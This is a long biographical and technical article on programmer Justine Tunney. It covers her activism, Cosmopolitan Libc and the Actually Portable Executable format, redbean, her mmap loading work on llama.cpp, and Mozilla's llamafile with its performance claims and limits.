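# Justine Tunney and the case for AI that runs on people's own computers

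## From Occupy Wall Street to programs that run on any computer, 2011 to early 2023

Justine Tunney (born 1984) is an American programmer who wrote llamafile, a tool that packs an AI language model and the software to run it into one file, and Cosmopolitan Libc, the software library that lets such a file run on several kinds of computer. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, calls her an activist who started out as a cybersecurity hacker in a short profile titled *Justine Tunney*. She has also argued, in talks and essays, that people should be able to run AI on hardware they own instead of depending on a few companies for it. Many people hold that view, but hers draws interest because she builds the tools needed to do this, and anyone can download and test them.

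### Hosted models and local ones

A trained language model, like the ones behind ChatGPT, is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and after that they stay fixed. To run the model, a program turns the user's text into numbers and combines them with the weights to work out what should come next. This process is called inference, and the program that does it can be quite small. Most of the expense goes into producing the weights, and anyone with the weights file and a large enough computer can run the model.

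The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own servers. Users send their text to the company, whose computers run the inference and return the answer. The company can therefore keep a copy of the text, refuse a request, raise the price or withdraw the model. An open-weight model has weights the public can download, whether or not the developer also publishes its training data and code. Such a model makes local AI possible, which is inference on a computer the user controls, without using anyone else's servers. Mozilla.ai, which now maintains Tunney's tool, promotes it on the page *llamafile* as a way to run models privately, offline and with control over data and cost. Local use also removes any checks the company would have applied, which is the starting point of the case for restricting open models.

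The practical obstacle is memory. A model with seven billion weights, small by commercial standards, needs 14 gigabytes if each weight takes 16 bits. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits but loses some accuracy. One common scheme divides the weights into groups of 32, stores one scale for each group, and rounds each weight to one of sixteen steps on that scale. Each weight then needs about 4.5 bits, including its share of the scale, and the model shrinks to just under 4 gigabytes. That fits in the memory of an ordinary laptop and is about the size of the example file in *Introducing llamafile* (Tunney, 2023).

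### Occupy, Google and the petition

Tunney first became known through politics. In July 2011 she registered the Twitter account @OccupyWallSt, which became the main account of Occupy Wall Street, the protest against corporate power and inequality that camped in a Lower Manhattan park that autumn. Newspapers later called her a co-founder, but she described her role more narrowly in February 2014, when other organizers objected to her taking back control of the account. She told BuzzFeed News, for its article *Occupy Wall Street's Final Implosion*, that Micah White had founded the movement by publishing a call to action in a magazine, and that she was the "founding organizer" who ran the logistics. She said she had not wanted anyone, herself included, to lead the movement, because a leader would have had authority over her.

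Tunney was working for Google, which had hired her as a software engineer in 2012, when she posted a petition on the White House website on 19 March 2014 titled "Transfer all federal administrative authority to the tech industry." 9to5Google's *Occupy Wall Street co-founder* (2014) reprints it in full. She asked President Obama to call a national referendum on three measures: retiring all government employees with full pensions, passing administrative authority to the technology industry, and appointing Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, "CEO of America". Some reports said she asked Obama to resign, but she at most implied this when she wrote that it was time for the "U.S. Regime" to leave politely. The White House had promised to answer any petition that reached 100,000 signatures. Hers had 26 after two days (Sampson, *Occupy Wall Street organizer wants Google to run the country*,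 2014) and 29 by the following Monday (TechZone360, *Could, Should Eric Schmidt Become CEO of America?*, 2014).

It is hard to say how seriously she meant it. The reporter for Vice (2014) called it a stunt and suspected some trolling, but Tunney gave consistent reasons. She told Vice that she had spent years as an anarchist fighting capitalism and had failed, and that if corporate government could not be overthrown, the next best thing was to be governed by a better corporation. She told the Telegraph, in remarks that appear in The Independent's *Occupy Wall Street leader calls for Google's Eric Schmidt to be made...*, that Google was a "benevolent corporation" and that she hoped to raise awareness of "radical solutions". In a tweet that January, which Sampson quotes, she was already praising technology companies for taking advertising money from capitalists "to build a superintelligence",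 meaning an AI far more capable than people. On its face, this is the reverse of what she has argued since 2023.

### Operation Rosehub

Her best-documented work at Google bears on what happens when software is open to everyone, though it has nothing to do with language models. Java programs often turn their data into a stream of bytes, send it over a network and rebuild it at the other end. In 2015 it became widely known that seven pieces of code in Apache Commons Collections, a popular add-on library, let an attacker send bytes that, when rebuilt, ran commands of the attacker's choosing on the receiving machine. A program that rebuilt data this way was exposed if the library was available to it, even if it never used the library.

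Large companies put out warnings, but many volunteer projects never heard about the problem. Tunney describes what followed in the Google post *Operation Rosehub* (2017). In March 2016 a Google employee, whom she does not name, began sending corrections to open-source projects that still relied on the unsafe versions. The fix was usually a single line. About 50 colleagues joined in, using the work time Google let staff spend on their own projects. A search through all the public code on GitHub, the main site for sharing software, took a couple of minutes and found 2,600 projects that still referred directly to an unsafe version. Tunney gives no exact count of the projects patched, writing of "thousands" at the start of her post and "many" near the end.

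She concluded that people can repair software on a massive scale, and that this works best when the software is open. According to press reports, an attacker had meanwhile used the same flaw to lock up the computers of San Francisco's transit agency, whose systems the volunteers could not inspect. Her point is fair, but the episode also showed the limits of such repairs. Projects that used the library only indirectly could stay exposed after the projects they relied on had fixed their code, and the tools that assemble Java programs did not reliably drop old versions. Outsiders could offer a correction but could not recall the copies already in use, just as nobody can recall an AI model's weights once people have downloaded them.

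Tunney signed that post as an engineer on TensorFlow, Google's software for building machine-learning models. She writes in *AI Training Shouldn't Erase Authorship* (2024) that she took her first AI job in 2015 and left Google in 2018, after six years there, to go back to writing open-source software as a hobbyist.

### One file that several systems accept

A compiled C program normally runs on only one operating system, partly because each system checks a file's opening bytes for a mark it recognizes before running it. Windows looks for the letters "MZ", Linux for a particular byte followed by "ELF", and macOS for a different mark. No file can begin with all three. In *αcτµαlly pδrταblε εxεcµταblε*, Tunney (2020) described a way around this, the Actually Portable Executable, which relies on two historical leftovers.

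One of them is in Windows, whose program files still open with a header and a short program, the stub, meant for MS-DOS, the system that Windows replaced. Windows hardly uses this part. Big Mess o' Wires' *A Handmade Executable File* builds a Windows program byte by byte and has to fill in only two fields of the old header, the "MZ" at the start and a number at the end that gives the position of the real Windows header. The space between them is free for other uses.

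The other leftover is in Unix, the family of systems to which Linux and macOS belong. Its shell, the program that carries out typed commands, can also carry out a file of commands, known as a script. Modern scripts start with a line that names the program meant to read them. The shell in the Sixth Edition of Unix, from 1975, needed no such line, and most shells today will still try a file without one. Tunney noticed, while studying old code, that the opening of a Windows program could therefore double as a Unix script. When someone starts her original version of the format from a Linux shell, this happens:

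1. Linux finds no mark it knows at the start of the file and declines to run it. The shell then tries the file as a script.
2. The file begins with `MZqFpD='`. To the shell this means "store the following text under the name MZqFpD", and the text runs on to the next quotation mark. The binary data of the Windows header ends up as a piece of text that nothing uses.
3. Ordinary commands come next. They open the program's own file for writing and put a Linux header over its first bytes.
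4. The script starts the file again. This time Linux finds "ELF", loads the machine code and runs it. The shell never reaches the binary data further down, which it could not have made sense of.

Windows skips all of this, follows the number in the old header to the Windows header, and starts the program from there. The four letters after "MZ" matter when a computer starts the file directly, with no operating system, because the processor then runs the opening letters as instructions. "qF" means jump ahead if the last calculation did not overflow, and "pD" means jump to the same place if it did, so the processor always gets past the header.

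Strictly speaking, the rules for Unix systems did not allow binary data inside a script. Tunney got them changed, with help from Jilles Tjoelker of the FreeBSD project. A more awkward problem was that a file that had rewritten its own header on Linux no longer worked on Windows. In *APE Loader*, Tunney (2022) solved this with a helper program of about 4 kilobytes, included in each file. The helper uses mmap, an operating-system call that makes a file on disk usable as memory without first copying it, and changes the header only in memory, so the file on disk stays the same. In her measurements, the time to start a program through the shell rose from about 0.2 to 0.5 thousandths of a second, a difference hardly anyone would notice.

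### What Cosmopolitan does underneath

Once the file loads, the program still has to send the operating system a request each time it opens a file or sends data, and these requests differ between systems. The request to write data, for example, is number 1 on Linux and number 4 on FreeBSD. C programs normally leave such details to a C library written for one system. Cosmopolitan Libc is a C library that contains the details for all of them and selects the right set when the program runs. Windows has no Unix requests, so the library imitates them with Windows' own functions. According to the project's description, the program's instructions run directly on the processor, without the interpreter or virtual machine that Java needs.

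Tunney (2023), in *Cosmopolitan Third Edition*, recalled starting out with an "unproven belief" that a better C library could handle the tedious work of making software portable. Her evidence that it had done so included the text editor Emacs, which on Windows loaded her settings in 1.2 seconds when built with Cosmopolitan and 2.3 seconds in the official Windows version. This comparison covers one program on one machine, and Tunney timed it herself. A more useful outside test appeared in LWN's *Leading items* (2024), for which a reviewer at the Linux news site built the command shell Bash, a small C compiler and some of the reviewer's own software. The reviewer hit some confusing errors while finding the right settings, but then everything worked. The reviewer also noted that full translation between systems is impossible, because some offer operations that others lack. Common operations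 work, newer or obscure ones may need separate code, and Tunney left out graphical interfaces from the start.

The files also run into trouble with software that expects the usual formats. Linux machines set up to run Windows programs may mistake them for Windows programs. The programmer Simon Willison writes in *Catching up with the Cosmopolitan ecosystem* that he had to override two security warnings before one would start on a Mac. Tunney (2026) says in *Social Animus* that security software flagged her programs as malware for years, because researchers had seen files that are valid in several formats only in attacks. These problems are not fatal, but they weaken the promise of a file that just runs, particularly for people who are not programmers.

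Tunney wanted her programs to last for decades without maintenance, like an old Nintendo cartridge. In 2020 she based that hope on the numbers programs use to make requests of the operating system, which had changed little in forty years, and on the x86 processors from Intel and AMD, which she thought were close to a universal standard outside phones and a few other devices. But Apple, unlike Linux's developers, does not promise to keep its numbers stable, and it was already moving its computers to ARM processors. By the third edition, in October 2023, Cosmopolitan was putting code for both kinds of processor into each file. On Apple's ARM machines it went through Apple's official libraries, so that there was "less chance that Apple will break your binaries".

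She also had a political motive. When programmers discussed the format online, she wrote that by 2018 it had become hard to share ordinary programs at all, and that makers of personal computers might get customers to accept the iPhone's model, in which software comes through the maker's store. She argued that this model would be harder to impose if more people relied on the oldest and most basic parts of each system. Her worry about a few companies deciding what may run on a person's computer therefore predates her work on language models.

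### redbean

An Actually Portable Executable can also be a ZIP archive, because a ZIP archive keeps its table of contents at the end of the file, where it doesn't conflict with the program's header at the start. Anyone can add files to the program with ordinary ZIP software, and the program can read them from its own file.

Tunney used this in redbean, a web server she introduced in 2021. To make a web application, a developer downloads redbean, adds pages and scripts to it as they would to any ZIP archive, and passes on the result. The recipient gets the server and the site in one file, which works offline and needs no installation. Willison (2022), in *redbean*, admired its "dazzling array of clever tricks". Tunney released the second version in June 2022. As she describes in *redbean 2.0* (Tunney, 2022), it fitted the server, the programming language Lua and the database SQLite into 1.9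 megabytes and ran on six operating systems. She measured 1.1 million responses a second on her own PC, but this was for a demonstration page requested from the same machine. A busy site on the open internet would handle far fewer.

Part of redbean's speed came from mmap, which lets it map its own file into memory and send the pages from there, still compressed, without first copying them. The same design can hold other data, such as a model's weights in llamafile.

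## Faster loading, a dispute over credit and the launch of llamafile, 2023

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, to people who applied for access. Justine Tunney (2023) recalled in a post that April that many of them had trouble running it on their own computers. The programmer Georgi Gerganov had already written ggml, a small library for machine-learning arithmetic, and he told the Changelog podcast that he had tried it out on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. His llama.cpp project, which uses ggml to run LLaMA, dates from 10 March 2023. A day later Simon Willison had the smallest LLaMA model running on his laptop. Willison (2023) wrote in *Running LLaMA 7B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro with llama.cpp* that Gerganov's quantization script had shrunk the model to 4 gigabytes.

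Tunney volunteered for the project within weeks. In an undated text on her website, she wrote that she had never liked the design of TensorFlow and that llama.cpp was closer to how she and other systems programmers work. It had only a few thousand lines of code and needed no other libraries, but it was slow to start.

### Why loading was slow

Each time llama.cpp started, it read the weights from disk and copied them into its own memory, rearranging many of them along the way. Tunney had the program print a line for every piece it moved while loading a model stored in two files, and it printed more than 200,000 lines.

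The copying also slowed later starts. An operating system keeps recently read files in spare memory, called the file cache, so it can supply them again without rereading the disk. The program's copy of the weights competed with the cached file for memory. When memory ran short, the system dropped the cached file, and the next start had to read the whole file from disk again.

The mmap call, which Tunney had already used in redbean, gives a program direct access to the cached file, so the copy is unnecessary. Operating systems have long loaded programs this way, and she saw no reason to load neural networks differently.

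The volunteers' first attempt, begun by a contributor called apaz-cli, replaced the component that read the file but left the loading code unchanged. The new component used mmap and then copied the data to the destination the loader specified. This cut loading time by 18%, which seemed a good result until the volunteers realized that they had kept the slow step, the copying. The weights are the same numbers on disk and in memory, so the program doesn't need to copy them if the file already has the layout that the program uses.

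LLaMA's files did not have that layout. The loader rearranged the tensors, the tables of numbers that make up a model, and built lists and indexes as it went. To avoid this work, the project would have to design a new file format, rewrite its conversion tools and ask every user to convert files of many gigabytes, without knowing whether the result would be better.

### A hack, a small change and a new file format

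Tunney tested the idea without changing the format. C programs get memory by calling a function named malloc, and C++ programs like llama.cpp usually end up calling it too. She wrote a replacement for malloc that handed out space inside a large mapped file. On the first run, the loader ran as usual, and everything it built ended up in that file. On later runs, the program mapped the file at the same memory address, so the addresses stored inside it were still correct and the model was ready to use.

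Once it had written a 13-gigabyte file, this version could start up and produce one token from the 7B model, at 16 bits per weight, in one second on her $1,000 computer. She reported this in the note attached to the code, llama.cpp's *Implement prototype for instant mmap() loading*, and added that the project should change the file format instead of relying on something so "heroic". She later called the code an "abomination" and threw it away, but it had shown that the larger job was worth doing.

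About a week later Slaren, a pseudonymous llama.cpp developer, found that the 7B model did not need a new format because it came as a single file with its tensors already in order. He changed the loader to record where each tensor lay in the mapped file instead of reading it into memory. This was the first mmap code to enter the main version of llama.cpp, and it gave people with the 7B model fast loading without converting anything. Windows has no mmap, but another contributor, oKatanaaa, helped the group use two similar Windows functions instead.

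The larger models were harder to load with mmap because each tensor was split across several files. In the two-file model, a row of a tensor might have its first 1,600 bytes in one file and the next 1,600 in the other. mmap can only place data in memory in blocks of 4,096 bytes, so it could not join such small pieces. The loader had been joining them at every start. Tunney moved that work into the conversion tool, which had to do it only once. The 65B model, previously eight files of 4.8 gigabytes each, became one file of 38 gigabytes.

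Tunney (2023) submitted the new format on 30 March in *Make loading weights 10-100x faster* and warned that it was a "breaking change". Existing files would not load until their owners converted them. Many people had deleted Meta's originals to save space, so she also wrote a script to convert the files they still had. *Rewrite loading code to try to satisfy everyone*, a later llama.cpp change by another contributor, made the loader accept the older formats and multi-file models again. It still used mmap by default but let users turn it off.

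### What "100x faster" and "half as much memory" meant

In her April post, Tunney announced that LLaMA now loaded "100x faster using half as much memory". The speed figure is for loading the weights, which happens before the model processes the user's prompt. It does not mean the model generates answers faster, and she warned readers that they would still have to wait for their prompt to be processed.

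Even for loading, Tunney's figure best describes restarting a model that the computer has used recently. mmap finishes almost at once because the system doesn't read the weights until the calculation reaches them. If the file is still in the cache from an earlier run, reading them takes very little time. Otherwise, the wait moves from loading to the model's first answer. A drive that reads 3 gigabytes a second takes about 13 seconds to read a 38-gigabyte file, with or without mmap. The developer cmp-nct (2023) complained in April that loading had "leaked into inference" and made timings unreliable. The faster restart is still useful to anyone who restarts a model often, as Tunney did while working on the code.

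Before the change, the weights could be in memory twice, once in the file cache and once in the program's own copy. The change removed the duplicate, which saved memory without making the model smaller. It also let several running copies of llama.cpp share one set of weights.

After a discussion on GitHub, some people greatly overestimated the saving, believing that a 30B model could now run in less than 6 gigabytes of memory because mmap fetched only the weights needed for each piece of text. Jeremy Howard (2023), a machine-learning teacher, corrected this in a thread on 3 April. Thirty billion weights at 4 bits each take up 15 billion bytes, and LLaMA uses practically all of them every time it processes text, because it multiplies its input by one table of weights after another. The one exception, the table that turns words into numbers, is a small part of the model. Howard thought the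 mistake arose because operating systems generally count mapped files as cache, not as memory the program is using.

Howard did not dispute that mmap helped. It saved needless copying, but he pointed out that it did nothing for a separate graphics card, which still needs its own copy of the weights. Tunney's post two days later was consistent with his correction. She gave the size of the 30B model as 20 gigabytes, which includes the scales stored alongside the 4-bit weights, and recommended it for computers with 32 gigabytes of memory. A computer with too little memory can still run a mapped model, but very slowly, because it has to keep fetching weights from the disk.

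### Who added mmap?

Slaren and Tunney fell out over the credit for this work. He gave his side in a post on the anonymous forum 4chan, which Tunney reproduces in her undated text. He wrote that her prototype was unworkable in a real program and that he had later seen how to do it properly in 10 or 20 lines. He also thought another change to llama.cpp, pull request 545, would let his code handle the larger models. A pull request is a proposal to add code to a project. He said he joined Tunney's chat server to discuss the idea and named her as co-author of his pull request, although she had written none of it. Then, he said, she unexpectedly opened a pull request of her own and asked him to close his. He did so and left the server.

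Tunney describes much the same events but says she was trying to protect Slaren's credit. Her pull request contained his work and hers as separate entries, and she asked the project to keep them separate so that its history would show who had written what. She says Slaren left after remarking that she seemed to have things in hand, and that she did not know he was upset. In her May 2026 essay, *Social Animus*, Tunney added that he had accused her of plagiarism and claimed even her changes as his own. In the passage she reproduces, he claims the short mmap change but not her file format.

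The code leaves little doubt about who wrote what. Tunney wrote the prototype and the new format, and she has said publicly that Slaren wrote the first mmap code the project adopted. He was right that the prototype was unsuitable for real use, and she had said so herself when she submitted it. The remaining dispute is over whether she should have asked him to close his pull request and whether the larger models needed a new format.

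He might understandably have felt overlooked. Tunney did not mention him in the message that accompanied her file format, and Howard's thread credited the mmap change to her alone and linked to the prototype, which the project never used. But Tunney did much to correct this in her post two days later. She called the work a team effort, thanked several contributors by name, and wrote that "you could say" Slaren "was the person who added mmap() support".

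She has since given two reasons for crediting him. In the undated text, she says she wanted to give him more recognition. In the 2026 essay, she says the credit gave him "a false sense of confidence" that led him to take on harder problems. The later explanation is much less generous and hard to reconcile with the earlier one. Neither changes what she said he had done, which matches his own account of the code.

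Tunney says that 4chan users harassed her for months over the dispute. She also says that the llama.cpp project removed her as a collaborator, which she did not contest, and that Slaren later apologized to her. She links to a Hacker News discussion for the apology, but this report relies only on her word for it.

### One file for the program and the weights

Tunney's next AI project still depended on llama.cpp. On 29 November 2023 she and Mozilla, which had already paid for some of her work on Cosmopolitan, released llamafile. It combines llama.cpp with Cosmopolitan Libc, and Mozilla acknowledged in its announcement that llamafile would not have been possible without both. The changes to llama.cpp had the same license as the original, so Gerganov's project could adopt them.

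Stephen Hood, who led Mozilla's open-source AI work, wrote in his launch article *llamafile* that he wanted running an open model to be as simple as double-clicking an app. At the time, people might have to install many Python packages, find a particular version of Nvidia's software and compile C++ code, using instructions that could be out of date within a day. The file formats also kept changing, and Tunney herself had made a breaking change that spring. Hood wrote that he and his Mozilla colleagues launched the tool about a month after deciding to work with her.

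Like redbean, a llamafile is both an Actually Portable Executable and a ZIP archive, in this case with the weights inside. On Linux, the format's small loader maps the program into memory. The program then opens its own file again and maps the weights, without unpacking them or copying them elsewhere on the disk.

For this to work, llamafile has to store the weights uncompressed, because a processor needs the actual numbers. The web pages in redbean could stay compressed because browsers can decompress them. The weights also have to start at a page boundary, where a page is the unit in which an operating system maps memory. Apple's graphics chips, for example, can use mapped weights directly only if they are aligned this way. Existing ZIP tools had no option for this, so the project wrote about 400 lines of code to add files at the right positions. According to the launch version of the project's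 guide, *llamafile*, ordinary ZIP software that supports very large archives can still open the result.

The creator of a llamafile can also include a short text file of default settings, so the recipient does not need to know the model's name or any of llama.cpp's options.

### Choosing code for the computer

Like other programs built with the third edition of Cosmopolitan, a llamafile holds code for both ARM processors and those from Intel and AMD. Newer Intel and AMD chips have instructions that process more numbers at once than older ones can. llama.cpp spends most of its time multiplying quantized weights, so llamafile includes three versions of the multiplication code and picks the best one for the processor when it runs. This let it use the newer instructions while still supporting Intel chips from about 2006 onward.

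Graphics processors, or GPUs, run language models much faster but were harder to support. A Cosmopolitan program contains its own C library, whereas GPU software needs the one that comes with the operating system. Llamafile could not include ready-built support for every GPU, so it contained the source code for llama.cpp's GPU modules and compiled it on the user's computer with a compiler already installed there. If this failed, it ran the model on the ordinary processor.

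Loading the compiled module left two C libraries running in one program, and they stored the private data of each thread, or strand of work, in different places. The first release of llamafile handled this by changing a processor setting before and after every call into the GPU libraries. This added four requests to the operating system per call, which was negligible compared with the work of running the model. Current versions avoid most of this overhead on Intel and AMD processors by adjusting their own machine code at startup, which takes about a millisecond, according to Mozilla.ai's *Technical details*.

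This was impressive engineering, but it meant that some people still had to install other software. On Apple's ARM computers, they needed Xcode, Apple's developer tools, to start a llamafile. On Linux, they needed a compiler and Nvidia's developer toolkit to use an Nvidia GPU.

Llamafile was still much easier to use than the alternatives, at least for people comfortable typing commands. Willison (2023), *llamafile is the new best way to run an LLM*, describes three steps on a Mac: download the file, mark it as a program and run it. A chat page then opened at a local web address. The example model, LLaVA 1.5, could also describe pictures and produced about 55 tokens a second on his machine, faster than most people read.

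Windows, the most common desktop system, cannot run a program file larger than 4 gigabytes, so the single file has only ever worked there for small models. A 7B model at around 4 bits per weight is already close to that size. The LLaVA llamafile fitted with about 30 megabytes to spare, but the other two example models, at 4.4 and 7.9 gigabytes, did not fit. Windows users had to download the weights for those two separately and tell llamafile where to find them. The limit still applied in 2026, according to Mozilla.ai's guide *llamafile*.

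### Sandboxing

The first release had no sandbox, a set of restrictions that limits the damage an attacker can do after taking over a program. Two days later, Tunney added one in *llamafile v0.2.1*. A malicious weights file might exploit a bug in the software that reads it. As the December 2023 guide *llamafile* explains, the program dropped permissions it no longer needed after starting. The command-line version could no longer use the network, and the server version could no longer open files. On Linux, the server could accept connections but not start them, so an attacker who took it over would find it hard to send out stolen data.

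These protections covered only Linux and OpenBSD, and only computers without GPUs. A rebuilt version in early 2026 lacked them, as Help Net Security's *Llamafile, Mozilla’s portable LLM runner, gets GPU support and a rebuilt core* noted, but they later returned with some changes. Mozilla.ai's current *Security* page says that a server using a GPU, which it describes as the common case in production, still has no sandbox. By default, the server can now also read any file that the user who started it can read.

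A more basic limit is that the sandbox is part of the llamafile, so whoever makes the file can leave it out. It protects people from some attacks through a trustworthy llamafile, but not from a malicious one. The project advises running files from untrusted sources inside a separate sandbox, such as a virtual machine.

### Keeping a model for years

Tunney and Mozilla also wanted people to be able to keep using a model they had downloaded. They would no longer depend on a company to host it, but newer software might not be able to read its weights. A llamafile keeps the weights together with a version of llama.cpp known to work with them. The launch announcement, which Tunney co-wrote, promised that a set of weights would "remain usable and perform consistently and reproducibly, forever". Willison suggested putting a llamafile on a USB stick and leaving it in a drawer as insurance against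 an apocalypse.

Hood connected this to control over AI. He expected that, if nobody acted, a handful of companies would dominate the technology and decide which questions a model would answer. Besides privacy and offline use, he stressed that nobody could change a local model's behavior without the owner's knowledge.

The design makes a long life more likely, though "forever" is too strong. On an ordinary processor, a llamafile has nearly everything it needs inside it, and mainly depends on future systems continuing to accept its format and the requests it makes. GPU support is more fragile because it also relies on compilers and drivers outside the file. Leaving the software unchanged also leaves any security flaws in place. Copies that people downloaded on launch day, for example, never gained the sandbox released two days later. Their owners could replace the program and keep the same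 weights, but they would first have to know there was a reason to.

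## Faster inference on ordinary processors and llamafile's life at Mozilla, 2024 to 2026

Llamafile made a model easy to start, but on a computer without a powerful GPU, the first word of an answer could still take a long time to appear. Most of that wait is prompt processing, in which the model reads its input, and it can take minutes when the input is an essay rather than a one-line question. Tunney was interested in these longer inputs. In *llamafile*, a talk she gave with Stephen Hood at the AI Engineer World's Fair in mid-2024, she called the tool a "word-crunching machine" and said she loved using it for summarization.

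On 31 March 2024 Tunney published a post, *LLaMA Now Goes Faster on CPUs*, about 84 new kernels she had written for llamafile. A kernel here is a short routine that does one kind of calculation as fast as the processor allows. Hers multiply matrices, or tables of numbers, an operation that takes up most of a language model's running time.

### Unrolling the outer loops

To compute each number in the product of two matrices, a program takes one row of the first and one column of the second, multiplies their numbers in pairs, and adds up the results. This is called a dot product. A simple program does this with three nested loops. The outer two choose the row and the column, and the inner one moves along them. Each step of the inner loop loads two numbers and does one multiply-add, so the processor often has to wait for data.

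Programmers often speed up a loop by unrolling it, which means writing out several steps in sequence so that the program checks less often whether it has finished. Tunney told her audience not to bother unrolling the inner loop, because computers can generally do that on their own. Unrolling it also leaves the number of loads unchanged, at two for each multiply-add.

She unrolled the outer loops so that the program computes a block of results, called a tile, at once. With a tile of 4 rows and 4 columns, each step loads four numbers from the rows and four from the columns, then multiplies each of the first four by each of the second four. That makes 16 multiply-adds from 8 loads, or half a load per multiply-add, a quarter of what the simple program needs. For a tile of *m* rows and *n* columns, the number of loads per multiply-add is 1/*m* + 1/*n*, a formula that also appears in UT Austin's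 course *Week2 vector registers and vector instructions*. The 16 running totals also don't depend on one another, so the processor can work on several at once.

Larger tiles need fewer loads, but the running totals have to stay in registers, the few storage slots inside the processor. Many Intel and AMD chips have 16 registers suited to this work, and a 4 by 4 tile would fill them with totals alone. Chips with the newer AVX-512 instructions have 32, each twice as wide. A 5 by 5 tile fits in these and needs only 0.4 loads per multiply-add. The best tile size therefore depends on the processor and the number format, and the edges of a matrix need smaller tiles. This helps explain why Tunney wrote so many kernels.

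### How much faster?

The kernels came out in llamafile 0.7. According to the notes in Mozilla's *Releases*, the new version ran 30% to 500% faster than llama.cpp, depending on the hardware and the weights. At the conference, Hood presented the same range as a gain in "CPU inference", but it applies only to prompt processing. The figures come from comparing llamafile with the March 2024 version of llama.cpp, using F16 weights (16 bits each) and Q8_0 weights (about 8 bits each).

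Tunney gave the clearest examples when she submitted the kernels to llama.cpp. On an Intel Core i9-14900K, a fast desktop processor, her changes raised the speed at which llama.cpp read a 215-token prompt from 13 to 52 tokens a second, cutting the wait from about 17 seconds to 4. This was with the F16 version of Mistral 7B, a model with seven billion weights. In her message, *ggml : add llamafile sgemm*, she called this a fivefold gain, but the increase was fourfold. On her own computer, the speed at which the F16 version of the image model LLaVA read a picture rose from 188 to 464 tokens a second.

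Only part of the Intel gain came from the kernels. Tunney also changed the default settings on Linux to leave out the chip's slower "efficiency" cores. When a program divides work equally among fast and slow cores, the fast ones finish early and wait. Someone who had already chosen a suitable number of threads by hand would probably have seen a smaller improvement.

Mozilla's *Llamafile's progress, four months in* (2024) reports a larger, tenfold gain, but compares the new llamafile with the previous one. According to the summary in Best of AI's *LLaMA Now Goes Faster on CPUs* (2024), the kernels were twice as fast as MKL, Intel's mathematics library, when the matrices fitted in the processor's L2 cache, a small store of fast memory. This favored prompts of fewer than 1,000 tokens, so the long documents Tunney had in mind would have gained less.

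### Why writing gains less than reading

When a model reads a prompt, it already has all the tokens and can process hundreds of them in one pass, so the processor can use each weight it loads for many tokens. But generating text takes a separate pass for each token, because each depends on the one before, as yaap (2024), a reader of the news site LWN, pointed out in *Portable LLMs with llamafile*. During generation, the second matrix therefore has only one column. By the formula above, a tile of 4 rows and 1 column needs 1.25 loads per multiply-add.

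Memory speed is a more serious limit. The weights are usually too large for the processor's caches, so the processor has to fetch nearly all of them from main memory for every token. If the weights take up 4 gigabytes and the memory supplies 50 gigabytes a second, fetching them takes 0.08 seconds, so the computer can generate at most 12.5 tokens a second, however quickly it does arithmetic. Better kernels may help it get closer to that limit, but only faster memory or smaller weights will raise the limit.

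The same limit explains why laptops can run language models as well as they do. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2023), compared Apple's M2 laptop chip with Nvidia's A100, a data-center GPU. The A100 can do arithmetic about 200 times as fast but reads memory only about 20 times as fast, at 1,935 gigabytes a second against 100. Karpathy therefore expected the M2 to be only about 20 times slower at generating a single stream of text.

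Tunney did report some faster generation. In the talk she mentioned a fourfold gain on Intel's Alder Lake chips while discussing generation, but gave no model or settings. Her measured fourfold gain, on a later Intel chip of the same mixed design, was for reading prompts. She was more specific in May 2024. Larabel (2024), in *Llamafile 0.8.5 Delivers Greater Performance*, quotes her as saying that "tiny models" had doubled in speed on AMD's large Threadripper processors, both for reading prompts and for generating text. This is plausible because much of a tiny model can stay in such a chip's cache, where main memory no longer limits the speed.

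The time that threads spend waiting for each other also matters more with small models. The threads split each multiplication between them, and all must finish before the next one starts. Tunney borrowed a solution from CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs, in which threads move through a calculation in step and wait for each other at fixed points. She said she could reproduce this synchronization on an ordinary processor in about ten lines of code. Her slide listed a 50% gain from it, again without the test conditions.

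### Kawrakow and the quantized formats

Tunney's largest speed gains came with formats that use a lot of memory, such as F16, but someone with an ordinary laptop would more likely choose a version with 4 or 5 bits per weight. She expected a gain of about 40% for Q4_0, the simple 4-bit format. The kernels did little to speed up k-quants, which keep more accuracy for their size by also quantizing the scales, but take more work to unpack.

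Writing on GitHub as jart (2024), Tunney explained that she had copied the code for Q5_K_M, a k-quant she particularly liked, into a tiled kernel, but the compiler could not unroll it in a useful way. She hoped that Iwan Kawrakow, who invented the k-quants, would design a new format suited to tiles.

Kawrakow made the existing formats faster instead. He couldn't get the gains through Tunney's code either, so he wrote a separate multiplication function and had llamafile call it for these formats. When he tested it on a 16-core AMD Ryzen 7950X with a 7B LLaMA model and a batch of 512 tokens, the prompt was processed faster with every k-quant than with F16. Tunney's kernels had made F16 the fastest format for prompts, but people short of memory couldn't take advantage of that. They could now get faster prompt processing from the smaller k-quant files.

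By late May, Tunney was saying that llamafile ran k-quants "consistently 2x faster" than llama.cpp. Later releases brought similar work to ARM processors and to the i-quants, another family of compact formats, according to Mozilla's release notes. Mozilla's *Llamafile v0.8.14* credits Kawrakow when it reports the combined effect of several months' work on prompt processing. A Core i9 went from 100 to 400 tokens a second, a Threadripper from 300 to 2,400, and a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer, from 8 to 80. The announcement doesn't name the model or format, so these figures can't be combined with Tunney's earlier ones.

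### What went back into llama.cpp

Tunney and Mozilla offered the 84 kernels to llama.cpp as soon as they were finished, but the license was an obstacle. The kernels were part of llamafile's additional code, which LWN editor daroc (2024) cited in *Portable LLMs with llamafile* as a reason not to regard llamafile as llama.cpp under a new name. That code used the Apache 2.0 license, while llamafile's changes to llama.cpp itself used llama.cpp's MIT license. Both licenses let people use and sell the software freely, but Apache 2.0 adds terms on patents and on marking changes that a project under the shorter MIT license may not want to take on. Mozilla, which had paid for the work, gave permission to release the kernels under MIT, and llama.cpp adopted them in April 2024.

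After llama.cpp took in the kernels, people could get the faster prompt processing for F32, F16, Q8_0 and Q4_0 weights without llamafile. This helped local AI, since many other programs use llama.cpp, but it also reduced llamafile's advantage. That same month, Mozilla called llamafile the "easiest and fastest way" to run many open models.

Kawrakow's code did not follow immediately, as Tunney's comparison in late May shows. He later developed his own version of llama.cpp. *July 2024* (Kawrakow, 2025) reports speed comparisons from that summer, using the original project with Tunney's kernels turned on as the baseline.

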